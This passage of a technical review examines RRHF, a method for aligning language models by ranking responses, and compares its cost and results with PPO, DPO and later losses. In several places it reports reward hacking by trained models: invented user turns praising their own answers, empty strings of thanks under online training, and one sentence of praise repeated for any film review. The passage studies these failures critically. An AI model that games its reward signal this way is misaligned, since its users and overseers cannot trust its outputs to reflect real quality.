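| RRHF, offline | 1 | No | Number and sources of responses, sampling method | 5 or 6 |
| RRHF, online | 2, or 3 with a KL penalty | Yes | As above, plus how often to update the sampling model; KL coefficient if used | 6 |
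| GRPO | 3, or 2 if a program checks answers | Yes | Group size, limit on each change, KL coefficient | 64 in *DeepSeekMath* |
| PPO | 4, or 3 if a program checks answers | Yes | Limit on each change, KL coefficient, advantage estimation, value-model training | 1 |

Some published counts of networks are lower than these because they leave out the reward model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives PPO three, and Lambert says that GRPO reduces the number from three to two. A network that is being trained takes several times as much memory as a frozen copy, because training stores gradients and other running totals for every parameter. PPO trains two networks and every other method in the table trains one, so going from four networks to three by removing the value model saves more memory than removing a frozen network would.

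Offline RRHF is among the simpler methods in terms of networks, sampling and settings. It loads fewer networks than DPO, which researchers usually describe as the simple alternative to PPO. The only thing it needs more of than PPO is responses per prompt. Of the PerfRL paper's two descriptions, "lightweight" fits the offline version better, while "medium complexity" fits the online version with a KL penalty, which loads as many networks as GRPO with a learned reward.

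RRHF moves some of its complexity from training to data preparation. Researchers still have to choose where the responses come from, generate them and have them scored. Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of generating responses, each with its own settings. These choices affect the result, but they are easier to manage than PPO's because a researcher can inspect the saved responses and rewards before training.

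### Hours, code and memory

RRHF added about 30 lines to Stanford's Python training script for Alpaca. On eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, sampling took 4 to 6 hours and training another 4 to 6, or 64 to 96 GPU-hours in total, excluding reward model training. The online version took about 30 hours, or 240 GPU-hours, partly because the software had to keep switching between generating text and training on it. Yuan and colleagues say online RRHF was slower than PPO, but they don't report how long their PPO runs took. Their paper therefore gives better evidence for RRHF's simplicity than for any claim about how much faster it is.

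RRHF uses more GPU memory per prompt than PPO, which the paper lists as a limitation. The ranking loss needs all the responses to a prompt at once, so the GPU must hold the intermediate results for all of them until it has computed the gradient. With six responses, this takes roughly six times as much memory as SFT needs for one response of the same length. Each GPU was limited to one prompt at a time, even with prompts and responses cut to 192 tokens. Memory use grows with both the number of responses and their length, so it would be much higher for today's reasoning models, whose responses can run to thousands of tokens. Comparing the responses in pairs adds almost nothing, since each comparison takes one subtraction.

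GRPO handles large groups more easily than RRHF because each response's advantage is fixed before the model trains on it, so the responses can be processed in small batches. Generating the responses takes the most compute. Lambert notes that researchers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, since the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the rest of its group.

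The extra computation for online sampling can produce a better model. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a method that trains only on correct answers. The offline version used answers collected beforehand, and the online version used answers sampled from the model as it trained. They performed about equally early in training, but the online version did clearly better later, once the model had moved away from its starting point. Offline RRHF avoids the extra computation but gives up this advantage.

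### What developers use now

RRHF has not become one of the standard methods. *WildTrace* (October 2026) describes a typical post-training recipe as a combination of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and names GRPO as a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant choice for training reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval* (2026) describes it as a new mainstream paradigm, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that it is widely used in mathematical reasoning.

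These are researchers' summaries of their field, and companies that keep their training methods secret may do something else. DeepSeek's own reports are firmer evidence for one major developer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company used GRPO for that model, as it had for the previous one.

*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) describes two successors to GRPO. GSPO corrects for changes in the model's probabilities over a whole response instead of token by token, which makes the correction less noisy. DAPO sets different limits on raising and lowering a token's probability and changes how data is sampled during training.

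In mathematics and programming, a program can often supply the reward by checking the answer or running the code, and GRPO then needs no learned reward model. Wang and colleagues treat training on such verifiable rewards as a separate branch of post-training. RRHF also needed no reward model when Duan and colleagues ranked programs by running them. For open-ended conversation, where no program can check the answer, both methods still depend on people or on a model that stands in for them.

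## Did RRHF match PPO in its authors' experiments?

In their abstract, Yuan and colleagues claim that RRHF performs about as well as PPO on both reward scores and human judgments. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which they also used to test the ranking loss. Each prompt is a conversation between a person and an assistant that ends where the assistant must reply.

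The researchers applied RRHF and PPO to three models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA, Alpaca and Alpaca-sft. Alpaca-sft was Alpaca after further SFT on the replies people had preferred in the dialogue dataset. They included it because earlier researchers had started PPO from models trained with SFT.

### Reward scores

Yuan and colleagues used the same public reward model to train models with PPO and RRHF and to score the trained models' replies to test prompts. Before scoring, they cut off each reply where the model began to write another speaker's turn, because a model could otherwise have raised its reward by writing a user turn that praised its answer.

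| Starting model | Reward before | Reward after PPO | Reward after RRHF | Perplexity before | Perplexity after PPO | Perplexity after RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 | 20.78 | 42.53 | 67.12 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.02 | 14.34 | 13.84 | 14.75 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 | 18.98 | 19.10 | 18.10 |

For these RRHF runs, each starting model generated four responses per prompt by diverse beam search, which penalises responses for resembling one another. Starting from Alpaca, RRHF and PPO both scored −1.03 in the final version of the paper. The table's −1.02 for RRHF comes from an earlier version.

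RRHF reached a reward of −0.96 when it learned from responses drawn by top-p sampling, which picks each token at random from the most probable ones. Best-of-4 sampling from the original Alpaca scored −0.97. RRHF could therefore match the reward of best-of-4 while generating only one response, which was Yuan and colleagues' goal.

The differences between methods are small. If the reward model follows the standard formula for preferences, top-p RRHF's lead of 0.07 over PPO means about a 52% chance that a person would prefer its reply. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs, so RRHF's lead of 0.06 when starting from Alpaca-sft could be luck.

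In the dataset, the replies people preferred had an average reward of −1.24, and the ones they rejected averaged −1.48. Alpaca scored higher than the preferred replies before any of this training. SFT on the preferred replies lowered its reward almost to the level of the rejected ones, and RRHF then brought Alpaca-sft's reward back to roughly where Alpaca had started.

RRHF's largest lead over PPO in reward, 0.28, came from LLaMA. But perplexity rose from 21 to 67, compared with 43 for PPO, which is a sign of less fluent text. Yuan and colleagues suggest that perplexity changed so much because LLaMA had no instruction training. That may also explain the lead in reward, since PPO can only reinforce replies that LLaMA already writes, while RRHF also trains it to imitate the best of six responses, two of which come from the dataset. The human evaluation covered only models trained from Alpaca,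 so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the RRHF version of LLaMA.

### Human judgements

The evaluators saw two replies to the same prompt and chose a winner or declared a tie. The final version of the paper gives these results for 100 pairs in each comparison:

| Alpaca after RRHF, compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred replies | 59 | 30 | 11 |
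| Alpaca after PPO | 27 | 48 | 25 |

Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms both PPO and the dataset's replies, but their results support this only for the dataset's replies. Leaving out ties, RRHF won 27 of 52 comparisons with PPO. If the two models were equally good, RRHF would win 26 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so one extra win is no evidence of a difference. RRHF would have needed about 34 wins for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Against the dataset's replies it won 59 of 70, when chance would give 35 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2.

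The result doesn't prove that the models were equally good either, since it is consistent with RRHF winning anywhere from about 38% to 65% of decided comparisons in the long run. The abstract's word "comparable" is a fair description, but "outperforms" overstates the result. The claim of superiority also appears in the earlier version, where it rested on only 25 pairs. RRHF won seven of them (28%), tied thirteen (52%) and lost five (20%).

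The evaluators often disagreed. On 30 pairs that all of them judged, any two evaluators gave the same verdict 57.7% of the time on average. In most disagreements, one evaluator called a tie and the other picked a winner, but in 15.6% of cases the two chose opposite replies. A margin of two pairs in a hundred could therefore easily have been reversed with different evaluators.

After reading the replies, Yuan and colleagues concluded that RRHF's were more detailed. One of their examples shows that more detail isn't always better. A user who wants whiter clothes has just heard that vinegar can bleach them, and mentions also using Clorox bleach. The RRHF model's reply endorses this and suggests baking soda as well, without warning that mixing chlorine bleach with vinegar releases toxic chlorine gas. The dataset's shorter reply does say that Clorox is more toxic than vinegar.

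### Was it a fair test of PPO?

The experiments use the same reward model to train and grade both PPO and RRHF. This treats the two methods alike, but the reward model's scores may not match what people prefer. The guide by GanjinZero describes the experiments as a proof of concept in which the reward model stands in for human feedback. Only the small human evaluation tests whether higher scores reflect human preferences.

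The choice of PPO settings is a more serious problem. Yuan and colleagues took them from trlX, an open-source library for RLHF, and say in a footnote that they belong to a run on another model, with 6 billion parameters. The library's *Examples* documentation describes PPO training of GPT-J on Helpful and Harmless dialogues with the same public reward model. The settings therefore came from a closely related task, but nobody had chosen them for LLaMA or Alpaca.

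PPO can be very sensitive to such choices. In *trlX*, their paper on the library, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) call reinforcement learning "notoriously brittle to hyperparameter choice" and say that finding the best settings often takes an extensive search. When they trained models on the helpful part of the dialogues, they used learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.000008, depending on model size. They also found large batches critical. The models overfitted the reward model if training went on too long or the KL penalty was too weak, so the researchers stopped runs early.

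With these precautions, their PPO models won at least 60% of human comparisons against SFT models of the same size, from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. These results aren't directly comparable with RRHF's, because the opponents were different, but they show that PPO could produce a clear improvement on this kind of data.

Yuan and colleagues don't describe a similar search for their own PPO runs, although they tried several ways of generating responses for RRHF. A better-tuned PPO might have scored higher, and later researchers tested this. But RRHF was meant to replace PPO because PPO is hard to tune, and RRHF worked with ordinary fine-tuning settings. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a team with little time for tuning would do about as well with RRHF as with PPO, though it doesn't show how RRHF compares with the best-tuned PPO.

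RRHF also trained on the dataset's two replies to each prompt, which PPO did not use. This probably mattered, since when RRHF started from Alpaca and used only Alpaca's own responses, its reward fell to −1.08, slightly below PPO's.

### Film reviews

A smaller experiment shows the effect of the extra data more directly. A version of GPT-2 received up to 64 tokens of a real film review from IMDB and had to continue it in a positive tone, writing up to 48 more tokens. A sentiment classifier gave higher rewards to more positive text.

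Yuan and colleagues copied the PPO results for this task from an earlier paper instead of running PPO themselves. That paper, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022), tested reinforcement learning on several text-generation tasks. To keep the comparison fair, Yuan and colleagues used the same classifier, length limits and starting model, which had already been trained on positive reviews with SFT. In the RRHF runs below, the model generated its responses before training began.

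| Training after SFT | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.796 | 42.9 |
| RRHF, model's own responses only | 0.799 | 32.1 |
| RRHF, also using the dataset's text | 0.861 | 32.1 |

When it ranked only the model's own responses, RRHF matched PPO almost exactly. Nearly all of its lead came from adding the reviews' real continuations to the responses it ranked. RRHF has the advantage of being able to use such text, but its 0.861 therefore reflects more training data as well as a different algorithm.

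The PPO figure is the right one for a comparison from the same starting point, but it isn't the best result Ramamurthy and colleagues obtained. PPO applied directly to GPT-2, without SFT, averaged 0.838 over five runs. NLPO, their variant of PPO that rules out improbable tokens, averaged 0.858, also without SFT. Its standard deviation was 0.029, so RRHF's 0.861 is not a meaningful improvement.

A model can also easily get a high reward on this task by writing badly. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that, without a limit on how far it could drift, the model learned to produce stock praise, such as recommending the film to everyone, regardless of the review so far. With a limit, PPO's reward was only 0.626, but its perplexity stayed at 35.0. Differences between rewards around 0.8 therefore partly reflect reward hacking.

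The measurement behind RRHF's lower perplexity is suspicious, so it may not show that RRHF avoided this problem. Yuan and colleagues trained four RRHF models on the task, two of them with online sampling. The models' rewards ranged from 0.635 to 0.990, yet their perplexities all fell between 32.077 and 32.088. Ramamurthy and colleagues found more variation than that just from repeating the test on untrained GPT-2, whose perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.137. Models that behave so differently should not have almost identical perplexities. Yuan and colleagues also noticed the lack of variation, and found that one of the online models repeated the same sentence of praise for different reviews.

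### Wombat

For the chatbot Wombat, Yuan and colleagues replaced the public reward model with ChatGPT's ratings. They started from Alpaca and reused its training prompts. Each prompt had two responses from ChatGPT and one each from LLaMA, Alpaca and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to InstructGPT. Training took four hours on eight A100 GPUs.

In April 2023 GanjinZero published the results of three comparisons on the 80 questions that the developers of Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, had used to test it:

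| Opponent | Opponent's score | Wombat's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 567 | 616 |
| LLaMA after SFT on ChatGPT's responses | 574 | 612 |
| ChatGPT | 669 | 548 |

The comparison with the SFT model is the most informative, because both chatbots learned from ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Wombat led by 38 points, or about half a point per question. This supports the paper's claim that RRHF can do better than SFT with similar resources, but it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the ranking loss. Wombat also had the advantage of starting from Alpaca, which was already instruction-tuned, while the SFT model started from LLaMA.

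Wombat's score also depended on which model it was compared with. It was 68 points lower against ChatGPT than against Alpaca, a larger difference than its 49-point lead over Alpaca, so the scores are comparable only within each pair.

Neither the paper nor the guide names the judge. GPT-4 is the most likely candidate, since the Vicuna Team (2023) had used it two weeks earlier for an evaluation they described as "fun and non-scientific". But GanjinZero also thanks two colleagues for help with evaluation, without saying which evaluation, so they may have been the judges. The judge's identity matters because Wombat was trained on ChatGPT's ratings. If ChatGPT was also the judge, this test had the same weakness as the main experiment, because one model both guided the training and graded the result.

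The sample answers are less impressive than the scores. Yuan and colleagues present them as signs of general knowledge and an ability to follow instructions. In one answer, the model says wombats live in New Zealand as well as Australia, although they live only in Australia. When prompted to help a six-year-old work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer, it writes "6+7 equals 13" in its third sentence.

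## Why do the sampled responses matter so much?

Both of RRHF's losses use only the responses in each prompt's group, so a better answer outside the group has no direct effect on training. Yuan and colleagues varied the source of the responses more than any other part of the method.

### The sampling schemes

In most runs on the dialogue dataset, each group held the dataset's two replies and four from the starting model. The model generated its four, of up to 128 tokens each, in one of three ways:

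- Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the four most probable at every step. The four that survive tend to be very similar.
- Diverse beam search adds a penalty for similarity.
- Top-p sampling draws from the most probable tokens up to a total probability of p, here 1.0, which excludes nothing.

Some runs used only the two dataset replies, and one used only Alpaca's own four responses. In repeated rounds, the trained model generated four new responses to each prompt, which replaced the old ones in the next round of training. In online sampling, a copy of the model generated responses during training and was replaced by an updated copy every 32 updates.

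The table shows the runs that sampled responses once, before training. The third column gives the average reward of all the training responses, and the fourth gives the average reward of the best response for each prompt.

| Starting model (reward before) | Training responses | Average of all | Average of the best | Reward after RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (−1.89) | Dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
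| Alpaca (−1.18) | Dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca-sft (−1.46) | Dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Dataset and beam search | −2.26 | −1.26 | −1.27 |
| Alpaca | Dataset and beam search | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca-sft | Dataset and beam search | −1.50 | −1.15 | −1.14 |
| LLaMA | Dataset and diverse beam search | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | Dataset and diverse beam search | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
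| Alpaca-sft | Dataset and diverse beam search | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | Diverse beam search only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |

Three models that started with very different rewards all ended at a reward of −1.31 when trained only on the dataset's replies. This training raised LLaMA's reward by 0.58 but lowered Alpaca's by 0.13, because Alpaca's own replies already scored higher than the dataset's.

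The two models' results differed again when each model's own responses were added. Alpaca's responses were often better than the dataset's, so the average score of the best responses rose from −1.28 to −0.95, and the trained model reached −1.02. LLaMA's responses were usually worse, so they left the average score of the best responses almost unchanged, and LLaMA finished about where it had with the dataset alone. Yuan and colleagues conclude that LLaMA did badly because of its samples rather than lower potential.

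The choice between diverse and ordinary beam search mattered less. Diverse beam search was slightly better for Alpaca, and ordinary beam search was better for the other two models. Yuan and colleagues ran Alpaca with diverse beam search three times and got −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, so a difference of 0.01 between schemes is too small to be meaningful. Top-p sampling, at −0.96, did better than all three runs.

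### Is RRHF a "best-of-n learner"?

In all ten runs, the trained model's reward was within 0.08 of the average reward of the best training responses (the last two columns of the table). Yuan and colleagues call this their most important finding and describe RRHF as a "best-of-n learner", meaning that it trains a model to write, in one attempt, a response about as good as the best of the n it saw for each prompt.

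LLaMA provides the clearest evidence that the trained model scores about as well as the best of its training responses. With beam search, the training responses had an average score of −2.26, the best ones averaged −1.26, and the trained model scored −1.27. If it had learned to imitate its training responses in general, it would have scored far lower.

The equation that Yuan and colleagues give for this claim doesn't match their description of it:

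expected reward of the trained model = maximum over sources of (expected reward of that source)

The printed equation averages each source's rewards and takes the highest average, whereas the text describes taking the highest reward for each prompt and averaging those. Suppose one source earns rewards of 1 and 0 on two prompts, and another earns 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so the equation predicts 0.5. But the best response to each prompt earns 1, so the average of the best is 1.

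The run that used only Alpaca's own responses helps to compare the printed equation with the description in words. All four responses came from one model and averaged −1.21, so the equation predicts a reward of about −1.21 if the four beams were similar in quality. The trained model scored −1.08, closer to the −1.02 average for the best of the four, so the description in words fits better. It is also the only one of the two that explains how RRHF can produce a model better than every source it learned from, which Yuan and colleagues say it does.

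Imitating the best response isn't enough to get this result. Without the ranking loss, Alpaca finished 0.14 below the average of the best beam-search responses, instead of 0.03 below it. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment, in which two multilingual models wrote 64 responses to each prompt and a reward model scored them. SFT on the best response alone lowered the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model's scores in all seven languages, by more than ten points in Italian. DPO, which also trained on a worse response from the same 64, left the model's scores within about half a point of where they started or slightly higher.

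Research on DPO also supports the idea that the quality of the best responses limits what a model can learn. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) sorted responses into five quality levels and varied the preferred and rejected responses separately. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the preferred one from low to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, changing the rejected one only varied the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%.

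But training with even the low-quality preferred responses doubled the starting model's win rate of 12.7%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports more generally that preference training can work when the preferred response is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two responses. The quality of the best response therefore doesn't strictly limit every method. It may limit RRHF more, because once the model ranks the responses correctly, it only learns to imitate the best one.

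### Repeated rounds

If a trained model is about as good as the best of its training responses, training on new responses from that model should improve it further. Yuan and colleagues tried three rounds of this with Alpaca, keeping the dataset's two responses in every group.

| Round | Average of the best training responses | Reward after training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | −1.02 | 0.07 |
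| 2 | −0.77 | −0.96 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −0.94 | 0.29 |

The reward rose each round, but by a smaller amount each time, and the gap between the model's reward and that of the best training responses grew fourfold. On these figures, the best-of-n claim holds for the first round but fails by the third.

However, the two columns measure different things. Yuan and colleagues scored the training responses in full, but removed invented user turns, which often praised the answer, from the test responses before scoring them. They report that test rewards stayed close to the best training rewards when they left these turns in, but they give no figures.

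The paper's table allows a rough check. Its average for each round covers six responses, including two dataset replies that average −1.50. Removing those two leaves the average for the model's own four. Before training, Alpaca's own responses averaged −1.21, slightly below its test score of −1.18. After round one, they averaged about −0.95, the same as the best responses the model had learned from and 0.07 above its test score. After round two, they averaged about −0.83, which is 0.06 below the best responses it had learned from but 0.13 above its test score.

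When measured consistently, the best-of-n claim holds up well for at least two rounds. But a growing share of the reward disappeared when the researchers cut the responses and switched to new prompts. The uncut responses were to prompts the model had already trained on, which could explain part of the difference, and the invented praise could explain the rest.

The second round did improve the replies somewhat. People compared 100 pairs of replies, each with one from the model after one round and one from the model after two. They called 90 ties and preferred the second model's reply in the other ten. If the models were equally good, all ten of those preferences would favour the same model only about once in 500 tests. In one example, a user wants to put all their money into a single stock that will beat the S&P 500. The first model describes the index, while the second tells the user to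 consider the risk of losing money.

If every round takes as long as the first, three rounds take 24 to 36 hours on eight GPUs, about the same as the 30 hours that online sampling took.

### Online sampling and reward hacking

With online sampling, which refreshes the responses far more often, Alpaca's average reward quickly rose to 0.34, while no offline run had exceeded −0.94. But perplexity also rose, from 14 to 64. Yuan and colleagues found the replies friendly but empty, with strings of phrases such as "I appreciate your help" and "You're welcome!" whatever the user had asked.

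Repeated selection makes reward hacking more likely because each update builds on the reward model's errors as well as its correct scores. Suppose the reward model scores expressions of thanks too highly. In offline training, a reply full of thanks can become the target only if the starting model happened to write one. In online training, a slightly effusive reply ranks first in its group, the model becomes more likely to write such replies, and the next groups contain even more effusive ones.

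Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 brought the reward down to −0.86 and perplexity to 19.8. Because RRHF uses only the order of the rewards, the penalty can work only by changing that order. Suppose one response has a reward of 0.30 and another 0.20, but the log of the probability ratio between the current and starting models is 40 for the first and 10 for the second. The penalty reduces their rewards to −0.10 and 0.10, so RRHF ranks the second higher.

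The penalised run scored −0.86, beating PPO and every offline version of RRHF. Yuan and colleagues conclude that online methods may achieve better peak performance, but they recommend offline RRHF where resources are limited because the penalty makes the reference model necessary again. Their evidence for better peak performance is thin because it comes from one run, graded by the reward model used to train it, and they report no human evaluation of its replies.

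The results on the film-review task were less encouraging. Without a penalty, online RRHF received a reward of 0.990 out of a possible 1, but the model kept repeating one sentence, "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone". With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the reward was 0.635, well below offline RRHF's 0.861. A weaker penalty might have done better, but Yuan and colleagues report only this one.

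### Does later research favour online sampling?

Most later research supports the view that training on newly sampled responses raises the best performance a model can reach, provided the ranking is reliable. Nearly all of this research uses DPO, not RRHF. The two methods use different losses, but both can train on stored or new responses.

The most direct comparison comes from Meta. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and varied how often they updated the model that writes the responses. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored answers to ordinary chatbot requests.

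| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, all responses sampled before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Online DPO gained nearly twice as much as offline DPO in mathematics and more than twice as much in conversation. Updating the sampling model every 10 steps was almost as good as updating it every step. Updating it every 100 steps still worked in mathematics, with an accuracy of 58.9%, but made training unstable in conversation. RRHF's online version has an interval of 32 updates, which is between these two.

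Xu and colleagues tested their models on the dialogue dataset that RRHF used, grading them with a reward model that had played no part in training. Offline DPO scored 0.611, DPO on newly generated responses scored 0.678, and PPO scored 0.718.

One reason for the advantage is that stored responses stop revealing the model's mistakes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online preference training exposes ranking failures that fixed comparisons can hide. RRHF can have this problem because its ranking loss is zero once the stored responses are in order, even if the model would misrank the responses it now writes. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, add that a model trained on fixed data can reach a low loss while moving towards bad responses outside that data. They suggest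 using a reference model or online data to guard against this. Offline RRHF has neither and relies on its SFT loss.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a mathematical account of the advantage for DPO in a simplified setting. Let C measure how poorly the starting model's responses represent those of the ideal model, and let ε be the remaining error. Leaving out constants, the number of comparisons needed is

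online: C × ln(1/ε)

offline, in the worst case: C / ε²

For an error of 0.01, C is multiplied by about 4.6 online and by 10,000 offline. The online learner needs fewer comparisons because each update brings its responses closer to the ideal model's, which makes the next comparisons more informative. But the proof assumes that every comparison reflects people's true preferences, and the replies full of thanks show what can happen when that assumption fails.

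Fresh responses also help some models more than others. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, using either the model's own responses or existing responses from other sources. The figures are percentage-point changes in AlpacaEval win rate.

| Model | Existing responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | +3.1 | +9.5 |
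| Zephyr, 7 billion | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | +0.2 | −1.6 |

After Zephyr trained on existing responses, a second round on its own responses added 12.5 points, while a second round on existing ones added only 3.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses from other sources, and benefits more from its own once it has learned the basic preferences. RRHF's results fit this pattern. LLaMA, which had no instruction training, showed no clear gain from its own responses, whereas Alpaca gained a lot.

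Some of the apparent benefit of fresh sampling may come from the model that ranks the responses. Offline DPO usually learns directly from human choices, while repeated rounds of DPO need a separate preference model to label the new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, separated the two effects on Anthropic's dialogue data. Offline DPO won 63.3% of comparisons on average, and three rounds of DPO won 72.7%. An offline method that also learned from the preference model's estimated probabilities won 68.0%, closing about half the gap without new responses. RRHF's main experiments already used a reward model to rank stored responses, so RRHF may gain less from sampling new responses during training than these DPO comparisons suggest.

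The same experiments show how much the results depend on accurate rankings. When the researchers reversed 30% of the training preferences, three rounds of DPO had a higher win rate than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. When they reversed 45%, which leaves the preferences only slightly better than random, the win rate was 37.6% for offline DPO and 11.3% for three rounds. Each round had trained the model further on the preference model's mistakes.

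Online training can also fail to help even when the judge is much better. In Zhang and colleagues' *CroCo* experiments, the reward model picked the better response 88% of the time on a multilingual test. The models had to learn from their own responses to get the full benefit, but online training did no better than training on responses sampled once beforehand. Lanchantin and colleagues got large gains in conversation, but their models also wrote longer and longer answers because the reward model scored longer answers higher. They therefore adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

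## How does RRHF compare with later preference losses?

Other methods of training on rankings without PPO followed RRHF: SLiC-HF and DPO in May 2023, PRO in June 2023, SimPO in 2024 and RePO in 2025. All of them can learn from two responses to one prompt by making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. They differ in how they score a response and in how long they keep increasing the gap between the two scores.

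### Six losses for one pair

In the formulas below, w marks the better response and l the worse one. The model score p is the average log probability per token, as in RRHF. T is the total log probability, R is the same total under the reference model, and g is the gap between the two rewards. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a difference in rewards into a probability of preference. The remaining Greek letters are settings the researcher chooses.

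| Method | Loss for one pair | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | max(0, p_l − p_w) − λT_w | (λ is 1 in the original) |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − T_w + T_l) − λT_w | Adds a margin, uses totals |
| DPO | −log σ(β[(T_w − R_w) − (T_l − R_l)]) | Smooth loss, reference model, no SFT term |
| PRO | −log σ(g(p_w − p_l)) − λT_w | Smooth loss, weighted by the reward gap |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(p_w − p_l) − γ) | Smooth loss, margin, no SFT term |
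| RePO | max(0, γ − (p_w − p_l)) | Adds a margin, no SFT term |

SLiC-HF applies sequence likelihood calibration, the 2022 summarisation method, to human feedback. Like RRHF, it combines an SFT term with a hinge loss, which drops to zero past a cut-off. SLiC-HF's cut-off is stricter because the better response must lead by a margin δ. The version given in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also differs from RRHF by comparing total log probabilities, which puts long responses at a disadvantage.

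DPO starts from the goal of RLHF, a high reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that best meets this goal has a known formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = β × log(P under the policy / P under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when two responses share a prompt. DPO puts the remaining difference into the loss that normally trains a reward model, and so trains the policy directly. This requires a reference model. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which has none, took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation on eight H100 GPUs. RRHF also avoids the overhead of a reference model.

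PRO, which Song and colleagues published in 2023, keeps RRHF's model score and SFT term but also accounts for the size of the reward gap between responses. When the model scores two responses equally, PRO pushes their scores apart a tenth as hard for a reward gap of 0.1 as for a gap of 1, whereas RRHF pushes equally hard in both cases. With more than two responses, PRO compares the best one with all the others together, removes it, and repeats the comparison with the rest.

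SimPO uses the same model score as RRHF, as Meng and colleagues point out. They chose it because it is close to what a model maximises when it generates text, whereas DPO's score involves a reference model that isn't used in generation. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) then replaced SimPO's smooth loss with a hinge. Without its margin, RePO's loss would be identical to RRHF's ranking loss for two responses.

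*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) finds that these are real differences, not just different notation. It reduces 33 methods to a standard algebraic form where possible. Nine share DPO's form, but RRHF and SLiC-HF each have their own. The result is less secure for RRHF and SLiC-HF than for the rest, because the procedure assumes a loss that always changes with the lead, and their hinge losses are flat past a cut-off.

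### One pair through training

In the wine-stain example, response A, the useful instructions, has 20 tokens and a reward of 1.2, while response B, the remark about nuisances, has 10 tokens and a reward of 0.2. The starting model, which is also DPO's reference, gives A a score of −1.4 and B a score of −1.0. The table shows each loss without its SFT term as A overtakes B, using δ = 1 for SLiC-HF, β = 0.1 for DPO, β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO, and γ = 0.5 for RePO.

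| | Start | Level | A slightly ahead | A far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Score of B | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| RRHF | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SLiC-HF | 19 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| PRO | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| SimPO | 1.95 | 1.31 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| RePO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

Only the zeros are comparable between rows. RRHF's ranking loss stops as soon as A is no longer behind, and from then on only the SFT term trains the model. RePO continues until A leads by 0.5. DPO, PRO and SimPO never stop completely, but their effect keeps shrinking. The factor that scales each update falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.12 in the last column for DPO, and from 0.86 to 0.27 for SimPO.

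SLiC-HF's values are large because it compares total log-probabilities and A is long. In the third column, A is more probable per token than B, but its total is −22 against −13 for B, so SLiC-HF's value is still large.

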